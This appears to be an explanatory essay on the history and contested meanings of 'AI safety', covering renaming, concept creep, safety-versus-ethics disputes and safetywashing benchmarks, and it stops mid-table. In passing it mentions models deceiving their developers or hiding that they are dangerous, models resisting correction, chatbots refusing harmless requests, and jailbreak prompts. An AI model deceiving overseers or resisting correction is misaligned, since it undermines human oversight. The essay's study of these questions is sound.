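# Has "safety" become a pejorative in AI, and does it affect hiring and funding for safety work?

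## What "AI safety" has meant, and what would make it a pejorative

AI safety is work to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes technical research, such as testing whether a language model will help someone build a weapon, and policy work, such as drafting rules for the companies that train large models. People disagree about which harms the term covers. Some use it for every kind of harm, from biased hiring software to a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. Others reserve it for work on the danger that future AI systems will wipe out humanity or cause a comparable catastrophe. That work is more precisely called existential safety.

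Since about 2024 some politicians, executives and researchers have used "AI safety" dismissively, several institutions have dropped the phrase, and some people who do the work avoid it. A pejorative is a word whose ordinary use conveys disapproval of what it names. If "AI safety" has become one, hiring and raising money under that name may be harder. Some complaints about the phrase are older than the political ones and came from people inside the field.

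### From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety"

The people who first organised around the danger of machines smarter than humans called their subject "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and used the term for a system that on the whole acts for humanity's benefit, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023). The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. In an online thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Bensinger also remembered the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting the new word, but when another participant later asked Russell, he denied having coined the name of the problem.

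"AI safety" caught on at about the same time. David Krueger, a researcher who has long worked on extinction risk, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people who feared extinction adopted the phrase around 2015 to make their concern look legitimate, by widening it to include ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which is about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design. The paper illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot for an office free of messes, it may disable its own vision so that it finds none. It may also knock over a vase that blocks the quickest route to a clean floor. The paper mentions superintelligent machines only briefly, arguing that accidents can be discussed productively without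 such extreme scenarios and that invoking them can make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

Andrew Critch, then a researcher at Berkeley, described the period in much the same way in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Critch said that people who cared about extinction used "AI safety" as "a euphemism" for preventing it, at a time when computer scientists hardly discussed bad outcomes of any kind. Critch suggested reading *Concrete Problems* while pretending that existential risk is ridiculous, and the paper still reads perfectly well that way.

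The paper by Amodei and colleagues clearly covers a wide range of problems, but the claim that it left out extreme scenarios for the sake of respectability is an inference, even if it comes from people who were there. Critch and Krueger are not independent witnesses, since they wrote a long report together in 2020. Amodei and colleagues also gave a different reason for leaving out those scenarios, which was precision.

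### Attempts to recover the narrower sense

"AI safety" is broader than "AI existential safety", which made the phrase awkward for anyone who still used it to mean preventing extinction. Critch had often heard people say that self-driving car navigation is "not really AI safety", which makes no sense to someone who takes the words literally. Krueger had the opposite problem as a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute. Yarin Gal, who held the same post, accepted "AI safety" as a description of his own research but turned down "AI existential safety".

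Critch and Krueger had promoted that longer name to end the confusion. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they wrote that the AI systems of the time were too limited to threaten human existence but did pose ordinary safety problems. Solutions to those problems might carry over to stronger systems, or might not and leave people with a false sense of security. They added that fairness and accountability, which few people counted as safety, could become matters of survival once AI had enough influence over the world. Later that year, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch defined the term as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction, or worse. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the podcast, uses a slightly different definition. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*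 (2023) covers any catastrophe that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", including extinction.

"Alignment", meaning work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend, served the same purpose for more people. MIRI used the word in drafts in 2014, but it became popular later. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another online thread, the researcher David Dalrymple dates its rise to 2018, when Rohin Shah adopted the word for a newsletter in April and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, took it as its name in July. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual term for technical work on existential risk.

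The meaning of "alignment" then widened too. Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, ties the change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate a list of fruit into French, but only if the user knew to start the list and let the model continue it. Engineers used alignment techniques to make models follow plain instructions, and work that most AI researchers had dismissed quickly became central to the industry. Researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. The term had originally covered only what a system is trying to do, not whether it has the skill to succeed.

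Krueger writes that "AI safety" is again shorthand for existential safety, although it covers other concerns as well. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) doubt that this narrow sense ever went away, and find it to be as old as the phrase. They distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that governs how they apply a word in practice. They argue that many safety researchers would endorse a broad definition if offered one, but treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Wikipedia's article on AI safety uses both senses within a few lines. It defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. This mix of senses is compatible with Krueger's account, and it means that two people who object to "AI safety" may be objecting to different things.

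### The renaming cycle

Linguists call the worsening of a word's associations pejoration and the improvement amelioration, as Grammarphobia's *On the euphemism treadmill* (2026) explains. "Silly", for example, once meant happy or fortunate. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known account of how pejoration repeats, which he called the euphemism treadmill. People coin a polite word for something distasteful, the word takes on the same bad associations, and they need another. Cambridge University Press' *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill* (2020) gives the series "latrine", "water closet", "toilet", "bathroom", "restroom", and warns that a new label may not improve people's attitudes. Pinker concluded that "concepts, not words, are in charge" in a 1994 newspaper article quoted in Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill*.

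If Pinker is right, an organisation that renames its safety work does little more than delay the stigma. But the euphemism treadmill is an observed pattern and hardly a law. Schaden (2025) points out in *Changes In Expressive Meaning* that, with one exception, nobody has supplied a precise mechanism for it. Without one, it is hard to predict how long a new name will stay free of the old associations, or whether it will pick them up at all when the audience doesn't know the old name.

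Nate Soares of MIRI has applied the treadmill image to AI. He prefers to speak of caring about "alignment", but adds that this word too is "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that a new one may soon be necessary. On Pinker's treadmill, a word becomes tainted because people dislike the thing it names. "AI safety" after 2015 and "alignment" after GPT-3 were instead diluted, losing their precision because more people found the words attractive and applied them to more kinds of work. Taint and dilution look alike from outside, and both push insiders towards a new name, but dilution is a sign that a word has prestige. The early changes look like dilution. The likelier case of taint came later, when people began using "AI security" for some work once called safety. Krueger links that change to the Trump administration and technology interests, who in his view treated "AI safety"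 as part of "wokeness", a hostile term for progressive politics on race and gender.

Soares has a separate objection to the word "safety" itself, which is that it presents one part of the goal as the whole. For Soares, the goal is to use AI to bring about extremely good long-term outcomes without killing everyone along the way. Someone who hears "safety" may conclude that a harmless but useless machine would count as success, or that the field wants nobody ever to take a risk. The technical sense is also very far from the everyday one. Following Yudkowsky, Soares would call an advanced AI safe if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

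Soares thinks humanity is on course to destroy itself with misaligned AI and wants researchers to slow down so that there is time to prevent it, so none of this is hostility to the field. The preferred name has also been criticized. In the forum discussion *Don't call it AI alignment*, one participant says that human values have led to world war and slavery, so aligning a powerful machine with them is not obviously good.

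### Word, work and people

Soares supports the work but dislikes a word for it. People can also object to the work itself or to those who do it. A person who considers AI-caused extinction a fantasy will think existential safety research is a waste of money under any name. Someone else may want safer AI but resent the people working on it, as the label "doomer" suggests. The label is usually hostile and refers to someone who thinks AI may cause catastrophe. People may also dislike those in the safety camp because they mistake them for another group. Krueger jokes that future historians will be confused because accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, lump the safety camp in with the AI ethicists, while the ethicists lump it in with the accelerationists.

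The difference matters for hiring and funding because a new name can help only with a label effect, which is the change in someone's response when only the name changes. A funder who objects to the work itself will still reject it under a new name, and may be irritated by the rebranding.

### Three tests

Philosophers of language disagree about where the disapproval in a pejorative comes from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* contrasts theories that place it in the content the word expresses with deflationism, which denies that such words have any specifically derogatory content. "AI safety" is an easier case than a slur because people still use it neutrally in job titles and report titles, so disapproval cannot be part of its meaning for every speaker. Disapproval may still have become part of how some groups ordinarily use the term, which can be checked separately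 for each group.

One way to check whether "AI safety" has become a pejorative is to see whether people in the field still apply it to themselves. People rarely describe their own work with an insult, so continued use of the phrase in job advertisements and conference names is evidence that it remains respectable, at least within the field. But groups sometimes reclaim an insult and use it proudly. People also abandon respectable words that have become vague, as Critch did in arguing for "existential safety", so the reason someone gives for dropping the word is better evidence than the fact that they dropped it.

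It also helps to swap in a neutral synonym and see whether the disapproval goes away. If a listener objects to "AI safety" but not to another name for the same work, the objection is to the word. But a neutral synonym is hard to find. Foster argues in *Busting The Ghost Of Neutral Counterparts* that even slurs lack the specially direct relation to a neutral counterpart that philosophers have assumed. They are related to their milder counterparts roughly as "chick flick" is to "romantic comedy", which don't refer to quite the same films.

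The common substitutes for "AI safety" are even looser. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a system's avoidance of unintended harm, whereas security concerns attackers and misuse. "Responsible AI" also changes the claim, which is why some of its advocates prefer it. In *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI* (2025), Andrew Ng accepts that an aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled pilot, but he places the danger of AI in particular applications rather than in the underlying technology. A listener who prefers either substitute may prefer the different work it describes. A plain description, such as "research on preventing harm from AI systems", makes a fairer comparison if the speaker means "AI safety" in the broad sense.

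Finally, opponents treat "safety" as a pejorative when they use the word itself as an accusation, but not when they call a rival's work "not real safety", which defends the word and disputes who can claim it. Companies' usage is also evidence, because they choose their public language with care. *What is Safety?* (Zou, Lima and De, 2026) analysed safety statements from leading generative AI companies and concluded that the way these documents present safety consolidates the companies' own legitimacy. A firm would be unlikely to seek legitimacy through a word that its customers and regulators despised. This is weak evidence about other audiences, however, and a company could praise safety in public documents while its engineers scorn the word.

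### One sentence, four listeners

Suppose someone says of a friend, "She works on AI safety." Four listeners may infer the following, though these are guesses still to be tested against evidence:

When someone says they work on "AI safety," a machine-learning researcher may not know whether they test image classifiers for robustness or write about superintelligence. A researcher who assumes the second will react according to what he thinks of that work and the people he associates with it. One common reply Critch heard in 2020 was to ask why anyone should worry about extinction when robots cannot yet fold laundry. That is an objection to the work, so calling the work "alignment" should not answer it. But a researcher who told Krueger they did alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff" was apparently reacting at least partly to the name. If that is typical, researchers should receive the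 same project more warmly when it is called "alignment" instead of "safety."

When someone says she works on AI safety, a US political appointee may infer that she wants to regulate American companies or make chatbots politically progressive. The word did not always seem a liability in government. In *Branding*, Steven Byrnes recommended "AGI safety" over "AI alignment" because, he said, politicians, bureaucrats and military leaders respond well to the word "safety". One reply relayed a friend's report from Washington that military leaders distinctly dislike the term. All of this is hearsay, but another participant's comparison with guns is useful. "Firearm safety" can mean teaching people to handle a gun properly, or it can sound like the first step towards banning guns. An appointee who hears "AI safety" in the second way is objecting to a policy he expects her to support. He might not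 object if she described a specific task, such as testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

The third listener is a user whose chatbot has just refused a harmless request. He may picture her as the person who wrote the refusal. This is not unreasonable on a broad definition of AI safety, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini count content filters and training against harmful outputs among its methods. But she may study something unrelated, such as whether models deceive their developers. Because he is annoyed at a product and connects her to it through the word "safety", a more specific name ought to make more difference to him than to the other listeners.

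People with no stake in these disputes may associate "AI safety" with seat belts and food inspectors, and mildly approve of it. An economics teacher at Smith College, writing in the same thread as Dalrymple, preferred the term to "alignment" because students new to the subject understand it far more easily. This is only one teacher's experience, and students may understand a term without liking it. Still, if most people do associate "AI safety" with things like seat belts, it is a pejorative at most among people who already have opinions about AI. An organisation that drops the term to please them may lose a name that everyone else understands.

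## How the meaning of safety widened, and whether it is now too wide

Engineers use "safety" to mean something close to what seat belts and food inspection provide. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from that meaning and argue that people who work on AI have stretched it in two directions. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to describe how harm-related concepts gradually spread to milder cases and to new kinds of cases.

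One of Haslam's examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone less powerful. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes how the term spread horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online, and vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single unintended act.

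### The engineering baseline

In safety engineering, a system is safe if it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers can rarely remove all risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable, and the answer differs between industries. Only harm to human health, property or the environment counts. Health mostly means the body, but it includes severe psychological injury such as trauma. Engineers also consider mental overload, for example in a pilot who reacts late because the cockpit displays show too much at once.

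Fearnley and Habli have three reasons for starting with the safety engineering definition. Many researchers already treat AI safety as an extension of safety engineering. International standards for electrical equipment and road vehicles use much the same definition, so it has practical effect. Engineers also broadly agree on what "safety" means, although Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that theirs is not the only definition in the field.

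### How the concept crept

To Fearnley and Habli, the most obvious horizontal creep is towards systemic injustice, meaning harm to whole groups or to institutions. The British government's AI Safety Institute counted biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, asked the government in 2023 for an "expansive" definition of safety, and its own list of harms included poor working conditions for people who help build AI systems.

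They also count existential risk as horizontal creep, because people who worry about it fear not only deaths but also that humanity will lose control of its future and its capacity to create anything of value.

The vertical creep mainly concerns health. Researchers have proposed safety tests for offensive language and effects on a user's emotional wellbeing, which traditional safety engineers would have considered too mild to count as safety problems. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems if they are likely to cause psychological harm, but doesn't say exactly what counts as psychological harm. Fearnley and Habli suggest that the widening comes partly from concern for vulnerable users, because an effect that is mild for most people can be serious for someone who is already depressed.

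They attribute both kinds of creep largely to the technology. A chatbot will talk to millions of people about almost anything, so it can cause many more kinds of harm than the control system of a nuclear power station, which did a fixed job within clear boundaries and could cause only a few.

This account has some gaps. Fearnley and Habli support it with quotations from policy documents and research papers, which show that people use the wide sense but not how common it is or when it spread. Their baseline also comes from a different profession. The people who popularised "AI safety" around 2015 were already worried about extinction, so for them that risk was part of the meaning from the start. Fearnley and Habli accept in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, as well as tracing a change over time. Calling extinction a new kind of harm is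 also odd, since killing everyone is the most extreme harm to human health. But an engineer would be unused to having no record of past failures from which to estimate how likely extinction is.

The choice of starting point matters because people disagree about whether the term's early meaning was narrow or broad. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) writes that for most of the previous decade only a small group used the term, and used it for catastrophic risks, while people who worked on biased algorithms or surveillance saw themselves as in separate fields. But Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academics and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had always used a broad definition, and that the British institute tried to narrow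 it in 2023.

Albergotti's version fits better with what Critch and Krueger remember about the phrase "AI safety." Nelson may still be right about the work, since people were trying to make algorithms less harmful long before they called it that.

### What Fearnley and Habli think creep has done

Fearnley and Habli decline to call the change progress or regress. They do think it has had good and bad effects.

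One benefit of the broader meaning is that risk assessors look at more of what can go wrong. An assessor who checks only the training data and the model's design may miss harm from how people use the system, or from two risks that make each other worse.

Supporters of a broad meaning also expect it to improve safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry developed the idea more than sixty years ago. If "safety" could mean any of a dozen things, the developer has to state which harms the case covers, how far it has reduced them and for whom. This benefit depends on somebody insisting on a proper safety case, because a company that only advertises its product as "safe" can use the word's breadth to avoid being specific.

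Fearnley and Habli also see drawbacks in a broad definition. A discipline that has to prevent every bad outcome may do none of this work well, and its name may stop meaning anything. Breadth can also cause infighting. Some researchers resent the inclusion of social justice, and others work on safe systems but don't want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, movements that give great weight to humanity's long-term future. A loose definition also makes safetywashing easier, because a company can present ordinary improvements in its models as advances in safety.

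### The case for a narrow meaning

Albergotti compares AI safety with the work of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects people from physical harm at work. He asks readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs, check every product for safety and cut carbon emissions. No organisation could do all of that, and he thinks the people who keep AI from helping to build bioweapons should not also be checking whether image generators depict enough ethnic diversity.

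This is a good argument against giving one agency every task, but it is less convincing as an argument about the word "safety". "Medicine" covers both skin complaints and epidemics, and we don't expect the same doctor to handle both. Albergotti also argues that grouping these subjects under one word exposes the less political ones to "toxic political discourse".

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants the risks to have separate names. He told Albergotti that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks", and that people usually think better about different problems if they keep them apart. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, would go further and drop the general term in most conversations, so that someone worried about deepfakes would say "deepfakes".

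Opponents of the wide meaning also cite the philosopher John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. In November 2023, the countries attending the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park signed a declaration. Tasioulas complained in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023) that the declaration stretched safety to include human rights and the United Nations' development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun".

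The declaration is worded more carefully than this suggests. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), the development goals appear in a passage about the opportunities of AI. Safety appears in a long list with human rights, fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias, which implies that it is distinct from them. The "particular safety risks" mentioned are those of the most capable models. But the signatories also want AI to be safe in a way that makes it "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which supports Tasioulas's reading.

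Tasioulas only partly agrees with the narrow camp. He went on to hope that the wide wording was a quiet admission that the existential framing had been "unduly restrictive". His colleague Brent Mittelstadt complained that the same summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and so had ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems. That two Oxford professors held opposite views of how widely the summit defined safety suggests that a good part of the problem is that nobody had settled the definition.

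### The case for a wide meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, the view that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This definition covers harms of any size and research that uses any method.

Their evidence that the field's practice is narrower than this comes largely from how researchers and organisations describe themselves. The Alignment Forum, for example, says it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AI may pose the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. An influential 2021 research agenda defines the safety of machine learning as making its adoption more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Such statements show what these people emphasise, but not that they would turn away a paper on privacy.

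Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of safety would be best. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why typical safety projects belong to one field and whether it helps reduce harm.

They point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and could apply to many kinds of harm. A language model writes both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained such things. If the field were restricted to catastrophes, it would have to exclude much of this research or justify keeping it. Restricting it to engineering methods would leave out the theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

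They imagine three research communities to judge which concept of safety would prevent the most harm. The first ranks every project by how much harm it should prevent. The second considers only projects about future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first community should prevent the most harm because it can choose the best projects of any kind.

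The wide definition does better in this comparison partly because Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that the first community can rank projects on their merits. Real funders and committees also respond to publicity, politics and whatever is easiest to measure, and it is easier to argue for work on a harm with known victims than on one that has never happened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would keep its place if it deserved one. They suspect that it does not deserve more priority than other work. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely will reject that, and may want a separate name for work on catastrophes to avoid rearguing the point for every funding decision. Much of the disagreement over the definition is therefore about how large the risk is.

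Harding and Kirk-Giannini also set limits on the Safety Conception, excluding questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed, and hopeful projects such as new forms of political representation.

#### A review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a similar case in *AI Safety for Everyone*, based on a review of published research. They searched two large academic databases for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They screened the titles and abstracts, read the full texts of the papers that remained, and kept 383.

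They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. From the most common to the least, these were:

- noise and outliers, such as blurred images or wrong labels that confuse a classifier
- lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can inspect
- system misspecification, where the designers misunderstand what the system is for
- lack of control enforcement, including goals that differ from what people want
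- unsafe exploration, where a system does damage while learning by trial and error
- adversarial attacks
- conditions that change after training
- undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction

The few papers that directly discuss extinction fall into the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary technological safety.

The result depends heavily on how they searched. A search for "robust" is bound to find many papers about robustness, whether or not the people who wrote them would call themselves safety researchers. The review also left out most preprints and all the online forums where people concerned with extinction do much of their writing, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The search closed on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The review is good evidence that a large body of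 safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it doesn't show what people mean by the phrase.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see three drawbacks in tying safety to extinction. Doing so may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public into thinking that the field studies nothing else, and create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe predictions of extinction. A narrow meaning could turn "safety" into a pejorative by creating such resistance, but this is a conjecture that a literature review can't test.

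### The dispute between safety and ethics researchers

People who study bias, surveillance and accountability usually call their field AI ethics, and many of them have been at odds with the safety camp for years. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a main complaint from each side. The ethics side argues that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised people (the "distraction argument"). The safety side argues that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to act on (the "scoping argument").

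Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate the two camps are by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. But the separation is less clear than these figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by counting each camp's keywords in their papers, and 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both camps.

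Safety research has meanwhile grown much faster. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety rose from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics for the first time, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Their definition of safety is deliberately narrow. It is based on the one leading AI companies use in their safety frameworks and assigns most research on bias to ethics, so they don't rest their argument on the classification.

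In a separate analysis of how researchers describe harm, only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race presented racial harm as a safety problem. Even papers about safety measures that had gone wrong, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English, rarely did so. Silva and Oduro argue that people call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depending on who suffers it, not on how severe it is.

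Of the 2,182 papers they classified as safety research, only 28 were mainly about deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling models. Almost three quarters were about interpreting how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well. This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that most technical work isn't tied to one kind of harm. But the classification used only titles and abstracts of conference papers, so it misses motives authors leave unstated and anything companies publish on their own websites.

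#### Who owns the word

Governments have named institutes and summits after "AI safety", and they invite the people they recognise as safety experts to advise them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundary of the field affects which experts politicians consult and which projects get priority. That gives ethics researchers a reason to call their work safety, and people who work on extinction risk a reason to resist the broader definition.

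Each side has accused the other of bad faith. Yudkowsky told Albergotti he guessed that the bias camp was broadening every term for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Critics quoted by Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, have accused the "doomers" of distracting the public from their own business interests. Neither side offers much evidence. Another explanation is that politicians needed a word everybody could accept. Tasioulas offered this as one possible reason for the wording of the Bletchley declaration, and Chen gives the same explanation for American policy.

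Chen's *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) criticises a speech in which the US vice president, Kamala Harris, called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk". Nelson favours this sort of wide definition, but Chen advises people who care about current harms to resist it. In his view, "safe AI" narrows policy however many harms it covers, because it turns political questions into administrative ones. Officials respond to a safety problem with audits, standards and reporting requirements. They are less likely to ask whether a company should be collecting data at all, or whether employers should have so much power over their workers.

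Chen draws a precedent from the 1940s, when the Truman administration presented the protection of Black Americans from white mobs as a "right to safety" from "lawless violence". Chen follows the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that this wording made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers had set out to end the violence but ended up modernising the police.

This is an analogy, and Chen was writing about two weeks after the speech, so he had no results to report. Audits can also produce the evidence people need to demand bigger changes. Still, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own definition gives him some support, because it places questions of power and legitimacy outside AI safety. An activist whose main concern is power would be included under the wide definition but might then find that power was not up for discussion.

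### Five projects under three definitions

The table below compares the definitions by applying them to particular projects. In it, "engineering" means Fearnley and Habli's baseline, "wide" means the Safety Conception, and "existential" means existential safety.

| Project | Engineering | Wide | Existential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a self-driving car from crashing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reducing bias in hiring software | No | Yes | No |
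| Training a model to refuse help with bioweapons | Disputed | Yes | Only for the worst weapons |
| Detecting when models deceive their developers | Only if it could lead to physical or similar harm | Yes | Usually |
| Preventing emotional dependence on chatbots | Only if the injury is severe | Yes | No |

All five count as safety under the wide definition, but none counts under all three definitions without conditions. Crash avoidance is the clearest case for an engineer, but it is the one that people worried about extinction used to dismiss as "not really AI safety".

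Hiring bias falls outside both narrow definitions of safety. An engineer would exclude it because an unfair rejection isn't an injury, damage to property or pollution, and someone who works on extinction would exclude it because the harm is too small in scale.

The bioweapon project is hard to classify because the harm is physical but a person intends it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* limits safety to settings without an attacker, which would make this a security project. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, would also class it as security, although it otherwise defines safety broadly, as covering any harm to people or the environment. Under the existential definition, the project counts as safety work if the pathogen could end civilisation, but not if it could kill only a few hundred people.

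Deception is a behavior rather than a harm in itself, so an engineer would want to know what harm it could lead to, such as a model concealing a fault in an aircraft. A researcher who fears that AI will escape human control would not need such an example, because a model that deceives its developers could also hide that it was dangerous.

Chatbot dependence is the clearest example of vertical creep because it includes both breakdowns, which meet the engineering threshold for severe psychological injury, and cases where a user only feels lonelier, which don't.

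### Does a wide meaning cause disapproval?

A wide meaning might damage the reputation of AI safety in two ways. The breadth itself could put people off, because a word that covers both extinction and rude chatbots sounds vague or trivial. Or people may object only to particular things the word covers, and a wider meaning gives them more to object to.

*Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) concludes from five psychology studies with 1,819 Americans that broadening a concept of harm makes the harm seem less serious. Participants learned about marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. If this carries over to AI, a person who mostly hears "safety" in connection with offensive language may take bioweapon testing less seriously too. But people can find something less serious without disapproving of it,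 and AI safety also covers extinction, which is not a marginal harm.

Some people may dislike a broad definition of safety for political reasons. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, found that people who define harm broadly tend to be more liberal and more concerned for others, although the associations were weak to moderate. They write that the left often sees growing attention to harm as moral progress, while the right often sees it as over-sensitivity. A conservative might therefore distrust a broad definition of AI safety before looking at what it contains. But these findings are correlations in attitudes to subjects like bullying and prejudice, so they are only suggestive about AI safety.

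Most complaints about AI safety itself are about particular topics grouped under it. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Albergotti it was absurd to group the survival of civilisation with the number of Muslim women in headscarves in pictures of car mechanics. He was attacking the diversity work and the people he thought had attached it to safety, and he treated existential risk as separate. In March 2024, an attendee at a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI worried that if safety included subjects like content moderation, conservatives might come to equate all of it with "woke AI". Krueger's account of the Trump administration's attitude suggests that something like this did happen.

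But the narrow meaning also attracts hostility. Heloise Stevance, an Oxford researcher, was disappointed that the Bletchley summit paid attention to harms "closer to sci-fi than real life". Lulu Shi called the focus on extinction dangerous because it drew attention away from people already harmed by surveillance. A wider definition would have addressed both objections. It can also win support. Nelson points out that teenagers' mental health and fraud against older people concern both Democrats and Republicans.

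On this evidence, which subjects people include under "safety" and who is listening matter more than the number of subjects. Including image diversity may alienate people who would be won over by the inclusion of consumer fraud. The shared name does harm when it leads someone who dislikes one subject to dislike the others.

An experiment could check this by giving all participants the same description of a bioweapon-testing project, labeled "AI safety". Beforehand, one group would read that AI safety also includes image diversity, a second would read that it also includes fraud prevention, and a third would read neither. If support for the project were lower in both of the first two groups than in the third, breadth would be the likely cause. If support were lower only in the image-diversity group, and mainly among people who dislike such work, the project would be losing support because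 of its association with that work.

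## The argument that work called safety is mislabelled

Some critics say that much of what researchers and companies call safety makes models more capable, restricts what users may read, or protects the companies that sell the technology. They doubt that the work is a kind of harm prevention, while people who argue over how broad the term should be mostly agree that it is. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, has a different objection. He thinks AI is not the sort of thing that can be safe or unsafe.

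### Safetywashing

The best-documented charge of mislabelling comes from inside the field. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many tests presented as measures of safety actually measure how capable a model is. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. If they were right, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety.

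They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary capability tests, such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled every test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis then gave them the set of weights, PC1, along which the models differed most. Applying those weights to a model's row produces a single number:

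capabilities score of model i = (B · PC1)ᵢ

This number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

For each safety test, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by safety score, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they have no consistent relation, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that correlates with capability that strongly is hardly distinct from a capability test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

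| Test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer (used as a test of alignment) | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
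| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −31.4% |
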